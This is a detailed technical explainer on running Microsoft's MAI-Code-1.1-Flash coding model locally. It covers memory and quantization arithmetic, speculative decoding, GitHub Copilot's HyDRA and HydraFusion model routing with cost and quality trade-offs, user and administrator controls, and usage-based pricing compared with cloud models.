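For someone choosing a model to run on a PC, a more serious rival is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. In June, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, pointed out that it scores 49.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, less than two points below MAI-Code-1-Flash. The two scores come from different test setups, so Qwen could easily be the better of the two. It also has only about a quarter as many parameters as Microsoft's model. At 4 bits each, Qwen's parameters take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit easily on a 32-gigabyte laptop, while Microsoft's model needs a machine that costs $2,200 more. Version 1.1 may have widened the gap, but Microsoft has published no SWE-Bench Pro score that would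 show it.

The best cloud models score much higher. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 78.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Microsoft figures collected in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026). It fails about one task in five, compared with more than one in three for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Microsoft ran Opus at its highest reasoning setting, which is slow and expensive, so the comparison shows what a developer gives up on hard tasks by running a model on the PC. The difference is likely to be smaller on routine edits.

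### MAI Code 2

Xu had promised larger coding models before the end of the year, and Microsoft released MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash at its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026. MAI Code 2 is for complex work such as difficult bugs and changes across many files. The Flash model is the closer successor to 1.1 and handles explanations, small edits and routine fixes. Both were available in GitHub Copilot immediately. GitHub offers Flash even on its free plan but reserves MAI Code 2 for paying subscribers (GitHub, 2026).

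The headline claim in Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* is that MAI Code 2 delivers 96% of Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the cost. The performance figure is an average over four benchmarks, and the individual scores in Aleinikov are much less even:

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
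| SWE-Atlas | 43.1 | 57.5 |
| Average | 63.2 | 65.3 |

MAI Code 2 wins on two benchmarks but loses badly on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov treats as a sign of weakness on complex work across a whole repository. Microsoft says the new models are not yet tuned for agents that work for very long periods, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2*. This is a notable gap, since Microsoft wants Windows to host such agents. The cost figure is based on a half-price promotion that ends in May 2027, after which the model will cost about 10% as much as Opus.

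Microsoft also compared MAI Code 2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which the Microsoft model nearly matched at 40% of the cost. GitHub added the OpenAI model's successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, to GitHub Copilot on the day of the announcement.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash may be the more impressive of the two models. It averages 61.0% on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, ahead of GPT-6 Luna at 55.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 53.9%, according to the Chinese-language report *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026). MAI Code 2 averages 67.0% on the same three benchmarks. Microsoft chose current rivals for comparison this time, but again ran the tests itself, using GitHub Copilot's command-line tool.

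Neither model has a PC version. GitHub lists them for its website, its mobile apps and the main code editors, all of which connect to the cloud. Flash is also in limited preview on Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI developers, and Microsoft plans to offer it on five outside platforms, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash*. Six weeks after Microsoft announced local coding, the model it had put on the PC was a generation behind the one GitHub Copilot's free users could use in the cloud.

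## Fitting the coding model into a PC's memory

Quantization cut MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 276 gigabytes to 53. The PC version fits in a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory but is still too big for most PCs on sale.

### The memory sum

The PC version still has all 138 billion parameters, so each takes up about 3.1 bits on average (53 × 8 ÷ 138), compared with 16 in the full model.

The KV cache needs memory too. For each token it has read, the model saves two lists of numbers in every layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new token. The key determines how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information that attention passes on. The size of the cache in bytes is:

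2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

For example, a model with 48 layers, 1,024 numbers per key and 2 bytes per number needs about 197 kilobytes of cache per token. A full context of 262,000 tokens would take 52 gigabytes, as much as the compressed model itself. Many newer models need far less. Measurements in the Nvidia forum post *(MiaAI_lab) New Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 recipe for 1× DGX Spark* give 31 kilobytes per token, or about 8 gigabytes for the same context. The speed of Microsoft's model, discussed below, suggests that its cache is closer to the smaller figure.

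Windows, open programs and the software that runs the model need the rest. VS Code uses llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, which needs some working space for intermediate results. The GitHub Copilot app also keeps some memory in reserve. *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM* (mniehaus, 2026) describes a virtual machine with 128 gigabytes, where the app found 102 free and limited the model to 80% of that. The limit was therefore 82 gigabytes, which leaves 29 for the cache and working space once the parameters are loaded. If Windows and other programs used as much memory on a 96-gigabyte machine, the limit would be 56 gigabytes and only 3 would be left. This probably explains why Microsoft recommends more than 120 gigabytes.

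In *Local AI in GitHub Copilot*, El Bruno (2026) describes what happens when the cache doesn't fit. He ran the model on a computer with hundreds of gigabytes of main memory and four older Nvidia graphics cards, each with 16 gigabytes of its own. The parameters nearly filled the cards, and llama.cpp ran out of memory when it tried to reserve a cache for the full context. The model started after he reduced the context, though he changed other settings as well. He suggests that anyone with the same error start at 32,768 tokens, an eighth of the full context, though an agent working on a large project could easily need more.

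### How quantization works

A 16-bit parameter can have any of about 65,000 values, but a 3-bit parameter can have only eight. Quantization chooses those values separately for each small group of parameters. A simple version works like this:

1. Divide a layer's parameters into groups of, say, 128.
2. Find the largest parameter in each group, ignoring minus signs, and divide it by 3. The result is the group's scale.
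3. Divide every parameter in the group by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. The results run from −3 to 3, so they fit in 3 bits.
4. Store the whole numbers and the scale. When the model needs the parameters, multiply each whole number by the scale.

The table shows a group of four parameters. The largest is 0.30, so the scale is 0.10.

| Original | Divided by scale | Rounded | Restored | Error |
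|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.20 | 0.01 |

The error can be as large as half the scale, or 0.05 in this example. With 4 bits, the whole numbers would run from −7 to 7 and the largest possible error would be about 0.02.

One unusually large parameter can make the rest of its group less accurate. If the first parameter were 1.20 instead of 0.30, the scale would be 0.40. The second and third parameters would both become zero, and the fourth would nearly double to −0.40. With smaller groups, each large parameter affects fewer others, but every group needs its own scale, which takes up memory. A 16-bit scale for every 128 parameters adds an eighth of a bit per parameter. Microsoft's 3.1-bit average has to include the scales, so the company must store nearly all of the model in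 about 3 bits per parameter or fewer.

Better methods use calibration, in which the developer runs sample text through the model to see which parameters affect its output most, then chooses the scales and rounding to limit the error in those. Vijayan says Microsoft needed both careful calibration and mixed precision, which means keeping more bits for some parameters than for others.

In a mixture of experts, developers usually keep more bits for the parts that every token passes through, such as attention and the gates. An error there affects every token, and an error in a gate can send a token to the wrong expert. These parts are also small compared with the experts, so the extra bits add little to the total size. If Microsoft kept 2 billion shared parameters at 8 bits and stored the other 136 billion at 3 bits, the total, leaving out the scales, would be 2 + 51 = 53 gigabytes. Microsoft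 may divide the bits differently, but this example matches the size of its model and can be used to estimate its speed.

### What limits the speed

The model uses 5 billion parameters for each token, which take up 1.9 gigabytes at 3.1 bits each. If RTX Spark matches the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, the model can generate at most about 142 tokens a second. Microsoft measured a median of 51.12 tokens a second on an RTX Spark PC with a 120,000-token input, a little over a third of that limit.

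Mixed precision accounts for part of the gap. The parameters that every token uses are the most likely to have extra bits, so the average for the whole model understates how much data the chip reads per token. In the example above, each token uses 2 billion parameters at 8 bits and 3 billion at 3 bits, so the chip reads 3.1 gigabytes per token and the limit falls to 87 tokens a second.

The model also has to read the KV cache. At 31 kilobytes per token, as in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the cache for 120,000 tokens is 3.7 gigabytes, more than the parameters. Compressing the cache therefore saves time as well as memory. The usual method is again quantization, applied to the keys and values as the model produces them. Storing them in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the cache to 1.9 gigabytes and raise the limit to about 55 tokens a second, close to Microsoft's result.

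Other models slow down in the same way. *How I Run Local LLMs for Coding (and Why the Quant Matters)* reports 95 tokens a second with a 6,700-token input and 52 with a 107,000-token input, on a desktop graphics card with a 4-bit cache.

The close match with Microsoft's result is partly luck, because the estimate assumes that the chip always reads memory at full speed, which real programs don't manage. Qwen3-Coder 30B generated 90.9 tokens a second in short replies on a Surface Laptop Ultra (Wiggers, 2026, *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra*). It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so at 4 bits each its limit would be about 180 tokens a second, twice the measured speed. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* gives 81 tokens a second for Qwen3.6-35B, also a little under half its limit. If Microsoft's model also reached only half its limit, it would generate fewer than 30 tokens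 a second with the long input. Microsoft's result is close to the full limit, so something else must be speeding the model up, most likely speculative decoding.

### Speculative decoding

Microsoft says speculative decoding and quantization make the model practical on RTX Spark. Speculative decoding works because a chip can process many input tokens at once but normally generates only one at a time. In a test in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026), a graphics card processed a prompt 35 times faster than it generated the answer.

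A small, fast draft component predicts the next few tokens, for example the rest of a line of code. The main model then checks all the predictions in one pass. It accepts them in order until one fails the check, replaces that one with its own token and discards the rest. If it accepts every prediction, it adds one more token. Each pass therefore produces at least one token, and with the right acceptance rule the output is as good as if the main model had generated every token itself.

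If the model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft component makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a). With three guesses and an 80% chance of acceptance, the average is 2.95 tokens. Code suits this technique because much of it is predictable.

In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) ran an 18-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8-27B, a model that uses all its parameters for every token. It generated 31 tokens a second on a machine with the same chip as the DGX Spark. At one token per pass, that speed would have required reading 558 gigabytes a second from memory, twice the chip's bandwidth, so the model must have averaged about two tokens or more per pass.

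The gain is smaller for a mixture of experts because guessed tokens usually go to different experts, and the chip has to read every expert used. *The economics of speculative decoding* (Finn, 2026) calls this "the expert tax". If a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token, checking three guesses along with the latest token involves an average of 7.6 different experts, almost four times as many as for a single token, assuming the choices are independent.

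In the example with 2 billion shared parameters, each pass would read 6.3 gigabytes instead of 3.1. At 2.95 tokens per pass, the model would be about 1.5 times as fast. With a 1.9-gigabyte cache, it would be 1.8 times as fast, because the chip can read the cache once for all four tokens. The limit is then about 99 tokens a second. Microsoft's measured speed of 51.12 tokens a second is roughly half of that, the same share as in the Qwen measurements. These estimates leave out the time needed to make the guesses and rely on numbers from other models, but they show that the measured speed is believable.

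vLLM (2026), the project behind another program for running models, found that the effect on speed depended on the drafting method, the number of guesses, the model and the kind of work. A developer may therefore see speeds well above or below Microsoft's median.

At 51 tokens a second, the model would take just under three minutes to generate 8,600 tokens, the full model's average for a task on SWE-Bench Verified. Running tests and reading files would take additional time.

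### The wait before the first token

A model has to process its whole input before it can start to answer. In theory, RTX Spark could do the parameter calculations for 120,000 tokens in less than three seconds. The real wait is much longer, partly because attention compares so many tokens with one another and partly because the chip has to convert 3-bit parameters to a format it can calculate with.

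Tests of other models on the DGX Spark's chip give a rough idea of how long input takes to process. Inkling 2 Mini processed about 32,000 tokens in 9.7 seconds (Anand, 2026, *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took 260 seconds for 400,000. A 3-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash processed at most 630 tokens a second, according to Hugging Face's *local ai registry*. At these speeds, an input of 120,000 tokens would take Inkling about 36 seconds, Qwen about 78 seconds and DeepSeek more than three minutes.

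A developer shouldn't have to wait that long at every step. If the software keeps the KV cache between steps, the model processes only what is new, such as the latest test results. But the developer can face the full wait again when opening a large project, or when returning to an old task after the software has cleared the cache.

Even a short message can involve a lot of input, because GitHub Copilot adds its own instructions and tool descriptions. This may be one reason the model took 95 seconds to answer a greeting on El Bruno's old graphics cards. He presents the result as proof that the setup worked and warns against treating it as a speed test.

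### How much quality is lost

Microsoft AI describes the PC version's scores on SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as "comparable" to the full model's, which are 72.6% and 62.9%. The PC version scored higher on Terminal-Bench, according to the Korean report by 송 (2026), *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다*. The loss from rounding the parameters was probably smaller than the random variation between runs, since rounding is unlikely to have improved the model.

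Some loss is still possible. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 problems, so chance alone can easily move a score by two points in either direction. Its tasks are also probably much shorter than the input in Microsoft's speed test, so they would not reveal errors that appear only when the model relies on a long, compressed cache. Microsoft ran the tests itself, and El Bruno's trial does not measure the quality of the model's code.

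Ivanov's trial is the closest independent evidence, though it covers other models. He gave five models six programming tasks in several languages, ran each task five times and checked the results with compilers and hidden tests. A roughly 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses fewer bits than Microsoft's model, passed 25 of 30 attempts, so low-bit models can write working code. But Qwen3.8-27B passed 28 at about 4 bits, using a fifth of the memory and less than half the time. All of Qwen's programs compiled, but four of DeepSeek's did not.

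The number of bits did not reliably predict the rest of the results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the small rival to Microsoft's model, passed only 17 attempts in a variant called qwopus36, which used about 6 bits. Ivanov did not run the same models at full precision, so his results can't show how much each one lost by using fewer bits. A single run can also be misleading. The model gpt-oss-120b passed all six tasks on its first run but later passed one of them only once in five attempts.

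The method of quantization can matter as much as the number of bits. The Nvidia forum post *Step-3.5-Flash on Single Spark with 256k context* compares two versions of a 196-billion-parameter model, both quantized to about 4 bits. An independent developer's version was a few gigabytes smaller than the official one and still predicted text better. It ran with its full context on a DGX Spark, but even with an 8-bit cache it used 125.5 of the machine's 128 gigabytes. Microsoft's smaller model leaves much more room for Windows and other programs.

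In *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash on a single DGX Spark*, Morishige (2026) found that the amount of reasoning made more difference than quantization. Ten tasks in Japanese took 29 minutes at the highest reasoning setting and 98 seconds at the lowest.

These trials make Microsoft's claim plausible for short coding tasks, but they provide much less evidence about an agent that works for hours with a nearly full context.

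### Which PCs can run the model

VS Code requires an Nvidia graphics chip with at least 96 gigabytes of memory and counts unified memory towards the total. The download is 52.8 gigabytes, and installation needs 54.8 gigabytes of free disk space. The developer also has to sign in to GitHub, even though the model runs locally.

| PC | Can it run the model in VS Code? |
|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra with 128 GB | Yes |
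| Surface Laptop Ultra with 24 to 64 GB | No |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Yes |
| Other RTX Spark PCs | Only with at least 96 GB, in practice 128 GB |
| PC with a typical GeForce graphics card | No, because the card has too little memory |
| Copilot+ PC without an Nvidia chip | No |

The other RTX Spark PCs include the ASUS ProArt P14, Dell's XPS 16 Creator Edition and MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+, according to 智东西's *首款RTX Spark电脑，开卖！可跑1200亿参数大模型* (2026). All these machines carry the RTX Spark name whatever their memory, so the name alone does not mean that a PC can run the model.

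The GitHub Copilot app seems less strict than VS Code. El Bruno got the model running with 64 gigabytes of graphics memory. The app also offered it to mniehaus, who had an ordinary GeForce RTX 5060 Ti graphics card. He first had to set up a virtual machine because Windows Server 2025 doesn't support the feature. If the model doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory, llama.cpp can keep part of it in main memory, but this is usually much slower.

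A PC with 64 gigabytes of memory falls just short. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) links to tests of a 64-gigabyte Dell machine, related to the DGX Spark, that had 58.8 gigabytes available. Microsoft's model would leave less than 6 gigabytes of that for everything else.

Owners of these machines can run smaller models instead. One is Qwen3.8-27B, which Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) calls practical for coding agents on a 64-gigabyte RTX Spark laptop. It can be slow, because it uses every parameter for every token. In tests reported by Voltgrid News, an ASUS RTX Spark mini PC generated fewer than 20 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 31 in Ivanov's trial. Microsoft's model has five times as many parameters but exceeds both speeds if the PC has enough memory to hold it.

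## Choosing between local and cloud models

GitHub Copilot is the first product in the plan to choose automatically between models on the PC and in the cloud. Developers can leave the choice to the Auto setting or pick the local model themselves. 송 reports that both options cover VS Code, the GitHub Copilot app and the command-line version. Microsoft's general Copilot is also due to use local models for some tasks, but Microsoft did not explain at the October event how Copilot will choose between local and cloud models.

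In VS Code the feature is experimental and off by default. The developer has to turn on local models, install llama.cpp, download the coding model and then separately allow Auto to use it.

### How a request reaches a model

Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, describe the router that Microsoft built for GitHub Copilot's chat in VS Code. One of their examples is the request "Fix the race condition in WebSocket reconnect". A race condition is a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, so the request is short but may be hard to carry out. The router handles it in four steps:

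1. It receives the developer's message, cut off at 512 tokens, and a few simple facts about it, such as whether it contains code or an error. It does not receive the project's files or any earlier replies.
2. A small language model with 149 million parameters scores the request from 0 to 1 on how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it needs. This takes about 55 milliseconds.
3. The router compares these scores with a profile of each available model, which Microsoft derives from public benchmarks.
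4. It selects the cheapest working model that comes close enough to meeting the needs. If none does, it takes the model that comes closest.

The router measures closeness by a model's shortfall, s = Σ wₖ max(0, rₖ − cₖ), where rₖ is the request's need for ability k, cₖ is the model's score for it and wₖ is the ability's weight. If the request needs 0.7 for debugging and a model scores 0.5, the model falls short by 0.2 before weighting. A higher score than needed in code generation doesn't offset this.

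To train the router, Microsoft had a cheap model and a strong one answer the same requests, and a third model graded both answers. A high debugging score therefore means that the stronger model is likely to do noticeably better at debugging. But about two-thirds of the sampled requests depended on the project's files, which made them harder to grade. Microsoft reconstructed some of the projects and gave the remaining requests a high score of 0.8 for every ability, which makes the router more likely to send similar requests to stronger models. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes a probably newer version of the router that learns from whole conversations when a message depends on its context.

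HyDRA's published tests cover only cloud models. GitHub could easily add the PC version of the coding model to the router, since this requires changing a configuration file but no retraining. GitHub has not published the model's profile. If it sets the cost of local work at zero, the router will choose the PC whenever the coding model's shortfall is small enough. VS Code excludes PCs that respond too slowly and marks the model "Too slow for Auto", but the developer can still select the model manually.

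The router in the paper runs on GitHub's servers, so a message may leave the PC even if the local model answers it. The harness edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine whichever model Auto selects, but with a cloud model it must also send the relevant code to the data centre.

Auto generally avoids switching models mid-session, because a new model would have to process the whole conversation again. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, such switches raised costs without improving quality much. The local version of Auto also takes the cache into account, so its choice can depend on where the previous step ran as well as how hard the next one is.

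If the local model can't respond, for example because it crashes or lacks memory, Auto switches to a cloud model before the developer sees any output. Auto doesn't switch when the local model gives a wrong answer, even one that breaks the program.

The fallback needs a connection, and choosing the local model does not put GitHub Copilot into an offline mode. Despite its airplane-mode demonstration, Microsoft promises fully offline chat in VS Code only with local models that developers add themselves.

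### Weighing quality, cost and delay

A more complete rule would give each model a score of

pV − c − wt

where p is the chance that the model completes the task, V is the value of a correct result, c is the price of the tokens, t is the delay in minutes and w is the cost of each minute's wait. The router should choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose a developer values a bug fix at $5 and each minute of waiting at $0.20. The local model has an 80% chance of success. The cloud model has an 85% chance, costs $0.60 and takes a minute and a half. These numbers are illustrative, but we can estimate the local delay from Microsoft's tests. The coding model processed input at 769.8 tokens a second with a 128,000-token context, so reading that much of a project takes about 2.8 minutes. Generating a typical solution at the measured speed takes about the same amount of time.

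| | Local, project in cache | Local, project not in cache | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the result | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.25 |
| Token cost | $0 | $0 | $0.60 |
| Delay | 2.8 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Cost of the delay | $0.56 | $1.12 | $0.30 |
| Score | $3.44 | $2.88 | $3.35 |

The PC is the better choice only if it already has the project in its cache. Even then, the cloud model is better if the local model's real chance of success is below about 78%, so an error of two or three percentage points in estimating that chance is enough to change the right answer.

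HyDRA uses a simpler rule, choosing the cheapest model that meets a minimum quality, without counting the value of the developer's time in the cost. This works reasonably well among cloud models with similar speeds, but a PC can take minutes longer than a data centre.

### HydraFusion

HydraFusion goes further than choosing one model. GitHub first released it as a research preview in the command-line version of GitHub Copilot and GitHub (2026) extended it to VS Code and the app on 30 September. It uses the same four abilities as HyDRA to choose one of three ways of working:

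- **Single:** one model does the task.
- **Cascade:** a cheap model produces a draft, and a quality check either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model.
- **Critique:** one model produces a draft, a model from another family reviews it without being able to change any files, and the first model revises its work once.

A cascade saves money if the check accepts enough drafts. Suppose a draft costs $0.10, the check $0.02 and the strong model $0.50. If the check accepts 70% of drafts, the average cost is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.50 = $0.27, a little over half the price of always using the strong model. If it accepts fewer than 24%, the cascade costs more. The check can also accept bad drafts, which lowers quality, but this calculation doesn't include that loss.

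A local model would suit the first step well because its drafts use no cloud tokens. The check would also catch some of the wrong answers that Auto's fallback misses. But the developer would have to wait for both models whenever a draft fails.

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* compares the system with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on three sets of coding tasks. One of them, CheckpointBench, is GitHub's own and is based on real GitHub Copilot sessions.

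| Benchmark | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 | Quality compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher |
| DeepSWE | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower |
| CheckpointBench | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower |

GitHub tuned HydraFusion on these same benchmarks and reported results for the best configuration, so the savings are probably smaller on new work. It also recommended the preview mainly for tasks a developer can hand over in a single prompt. Long sessions with many exchanges, which are common in real projects, were still to come.

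On 28 October GitHub merged HydraFusion and Auto's model selection into Copilot Fusion and made it generally available. Developers can choose Standard, High or Max effort. GitHub (2026) reports that Copilot Fusion at Max scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, within two points of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. It cost about half as much per task as Claude Code and took about 40% less time. This is stronger evidence than the earlier results because the index comes from an outside company.

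Local routing is less developed than the rest of HydraFusion. Nikoletich and Schaefer presented it as HydraFusion's next step, and Microsoft promised an experimental preview on Windows in October. The feature documented for VS Code is narrower. Auto can send suitable requests to one local model, the coding model, in sessions that run on the developer's own machine. GitHub did not mention local models when it launched Copilot Fusion, which now replaces Auto for some accounts, and it is unclear whether Fusion can use them in a cascade or a critique.

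### How often routers choose wrongly

A router can choose a model that fails when another would have succeeded, or use a strong model when a cheaper one would have been enough. Garg and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, with five cloud models to choose from. The savings in the table are relative to always using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the five.

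| Method | Tasks solved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice for every task | 86.2% | Not given |
| Always Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 0% |
| Always GPT-5.3 Codex | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Always GPT-5.4 Mini | 69.4% | 78.6% |
| HyDRA, highest quality | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| HyDRA, conservative | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| HyDRA, aggressive saving | 71.0% | 72.5% |

With the conservative setting, HyDRA failed on 61 tasks (12% of the total) that at least one other model solved. The aggressive setting raised that to 76. A cheaper model would have solved the task in 70% of cases with the conservative setting and 20% with the aggressive one.

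The 12% probably overstates how much a better router could gain, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail on the next. The best possible choice among the five models counts every lucky success, and no router could predict those.

Always using GPT-5.3 Codex solved only three fewer tasks than HyDRA's conservative setting and cost slightly less, which weakens the case for routing. Routing was more useful on a sample of 8,040 real GitHub Copilot requests, where HyDRA cut costs by 37.5% and kept 80.6% of the best possible quality. GPT-5.3 Codex kept 83.4% but cut costs by only 9.9%.

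Other routers face the same trade-off. In a separate comparison, OpenRouter's automatic router achieved 90.3% of the best possible quality at its highest-quality setting, but used a more expensive model than necessary for 68.4% of tasks. Microsoft's Azure Foundry router, at its balanced setting, did so for only 17.6% of tasks, but achieved 76.0% of the best possible quality, compared with 73.2% for always using the cheapest model.

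Routing is difficult partly because people disagree about what a request needs. Three people labelled each of about 3,800 requests, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. HyDRA's agreement with the final human labels was 0.40. Users can also try to deceive a router. Garg and colleagues cite 2026 research in which text added to the end of a prompt manipulated routers that consider cost.

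Microsoft then tested HyDRA on close to a million GitHub Copilot users, with a similar number in a comparison group. Responses arrived faster, and no measure showed a significant decline that users would notice. Microsoft estimated that the cost of serving the affected requests fell by 7% to 20%. The results are reassuring, but engagement and speed do not directly measure whether the code was correct.

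Choosing the wrong model is likely to do more harm when one of the options runs on a PC. The best and worst single models in the SWE-Bench test were less than five points apart, so a bad choice often made no difference. In Microsoft's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, the PC version of the coding model scored 66.3%, about 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. GitHub and Microsoft have published error rates for routing among cloud models, but not for choosing between local and cloud models, which is central to the October plan.

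### Windows ML, Foundry Local and the small models

Windows ML is the Windows component that runs AI models inside applications. It lets developers use a PC's processor, graphics chip or NPU without writing a separate program for each. Foundry Local is more complete: it downloads a model, runs it and lets other programs send it requests much as they would to a cloud service. Microsoft's *AI-Assisted Development powered by Local Models* (2025) promoted Foundry Local for use with GitHub Copilot a year before the San Francisco event. The GitHub Copilot app now accepts models from Foundry Local and from two independent alternatives, Ollama and LM Studio.

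Windows also offers applications small models for everyday text tasks, mainly Phi Silica, which runs on the NPU of a Copilot+ PC. At Build 2026 Microsoft extended its small on-device language model to capable graphics cards. Because such a model has only a few billion parameters, it can summarise a document or rewrite a paragraph using little power. The coding model is far larger and has to plan, call tools and correct its own mistakes over many steps, so an NPU cannot replace RTX Spark for running it.

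The two also run on different software. The GitHub Copilot app offers the coding model under "Windows ML", but the model actually runs on llama.cpp, which the developer has to install. mniehaus installed llama.cpp with Windows' standard installation tool and found that this version lacked the files for Nvidia's CUDA, which had to be added by hand. Microsoft wants to spare developers from managing infrastructure, but in November they still had to set up the local half themselves.

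A small, informal test by Visual Studio Magazine (2026) shows why a router can't treat all local models alike. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, fixed a tiny bug correctly in about 17 seconds. Qwen3 8B also fixed it but took about two minutes, and it needed about 13 minutes to summarise a five-file project. Ordinary GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemma 3 4B each answered the bug question in 13 seconds, but only Copilot was right. A router that chose only by cost and speed would have picked Gemma.

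### What users and administrators control

A developer has several ways to decide where the model runs in VS Code:

| Aim | Setting | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Let the software choose | Auto, with local use turned on | PC or cloud |
| Keep to the coding model | Select it under "On This Device" | PC, with a GitHub sign-in |
| Work offline | Add a separate local model, for example through Ollama | PC, with no sign-in |
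| Use only the cloud | Leave local models off and choose a cloud model | Cloud |

By default, some work still leaves the PC after a developer selects the coding model. VS Code uses other models for background jobs such as naming a conversation or writing a commit message, and GitHub supplies those models unless the developer changes the setting. To keep these jobs local too, the developer has to add a local model and assign it to them.

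Offline chat without a sign-in depends on an older harness that VS Code will remove in February 2027, and support for developers' own models in its replacement is still experimental. Developers can instead use Copilot's command-line version, which has worked with fully local models on networks cut off from the internet since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026).

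VS Code shows developers where a request ran. A response from the coding model is labeled "On-device" and shows a charge of 0 credits. Hovering over a cloud response shows the model's name. This information appears only with the response, so a developer using Auto finds out that a request went to the cloud only after it has been sent. Developers who need to know beforehand have to choose the model manually.

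Administrators can decide whether employees may use preview features, which include the local coding model, and whether they may add their own models. For Copilot Fusion, administrators can also exclude individual models and set the default effort level. Companies can send GitHub Copilot settings to employees' PCs through management tools such as Intune and Group Policy, as GitHub (2026) announced in July.

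These controls mostly determine which models employees can use. A company with one confidential project might want a rule that keeps that project's code on the PC and lets everything else go to the cloud. VS Code's documentation describes no such rule for Auto, so the company would have to rely on developers to select a local model each time they work on the project, or restrict them to local models for all their work.

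## What running AI locally saves

At the IFA trade show, Microsoft's Mark Linton talked of putting "unmetered intelligence", the company's slogan for local AI, "on every desk and in every home", according to Windows Latest's *Copilot buttons in Windows 11* (2026). For coding, the slogan is accurate. Microsoft AI promises "zero inference charges for local model calls" (inference is the work of running a model), and GitHub Copilot deducts nothing when MAI-Code-1.1-Flash runs on the PC. But the same model is very cheap in the cloud, so a developer would have to keep the PC busy all day for more than two years to recover the price of the extra memory.

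### How GitHub Copilot charges for use

GitHub (2026) moved its Copilot plans to usage-based billing on 1 June, though some annual subscribers keep an older system that counts requests. Each model has a price per million tokens, and GitHub converts the total cost into credits worth one cent each.

Providers charge different prices for input and output. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the provider charges much less for cached input, the part it has already processed and stored. OpenAI and Anthropic charge slightly more than the normal input price to store new text for reuse. The table shows four of the prices per million tokens in GitHub's *How model pricing works* in late November 2026. GPT-6 Luna is a small OpenAI model, and Fable 5.2 is a more expensive Anthropic model than Opus 5.5.

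| Model | Input | Input stored for reuse | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | $0.20 | No extra charge | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |

Paid plans include usage worth more than their price. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the $10 Pro plan includes $15 of usage a month, the $39 Pro+ plan includes $70, and the $100 Max plan includes $200. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. A subscriber who runs out can upgrade, buy more usage or wait for the next month.

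A local model therefore saves a subscriber nothing until the month's credits run out, unless the subscriber moves to a cheaper plan. It also saves nothing on code completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types, because they are already unlimited on paid plans. It can't reduce the cost of code review either, because GitHub chooses the model. A review at the middle effort level averages about $1.50.

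### A day's work at cloud prices

At 51 tokens a second, the PC generates about 1.5 million tokens in eight hours. That output would cost $1.80 from the cloud version of the same model.

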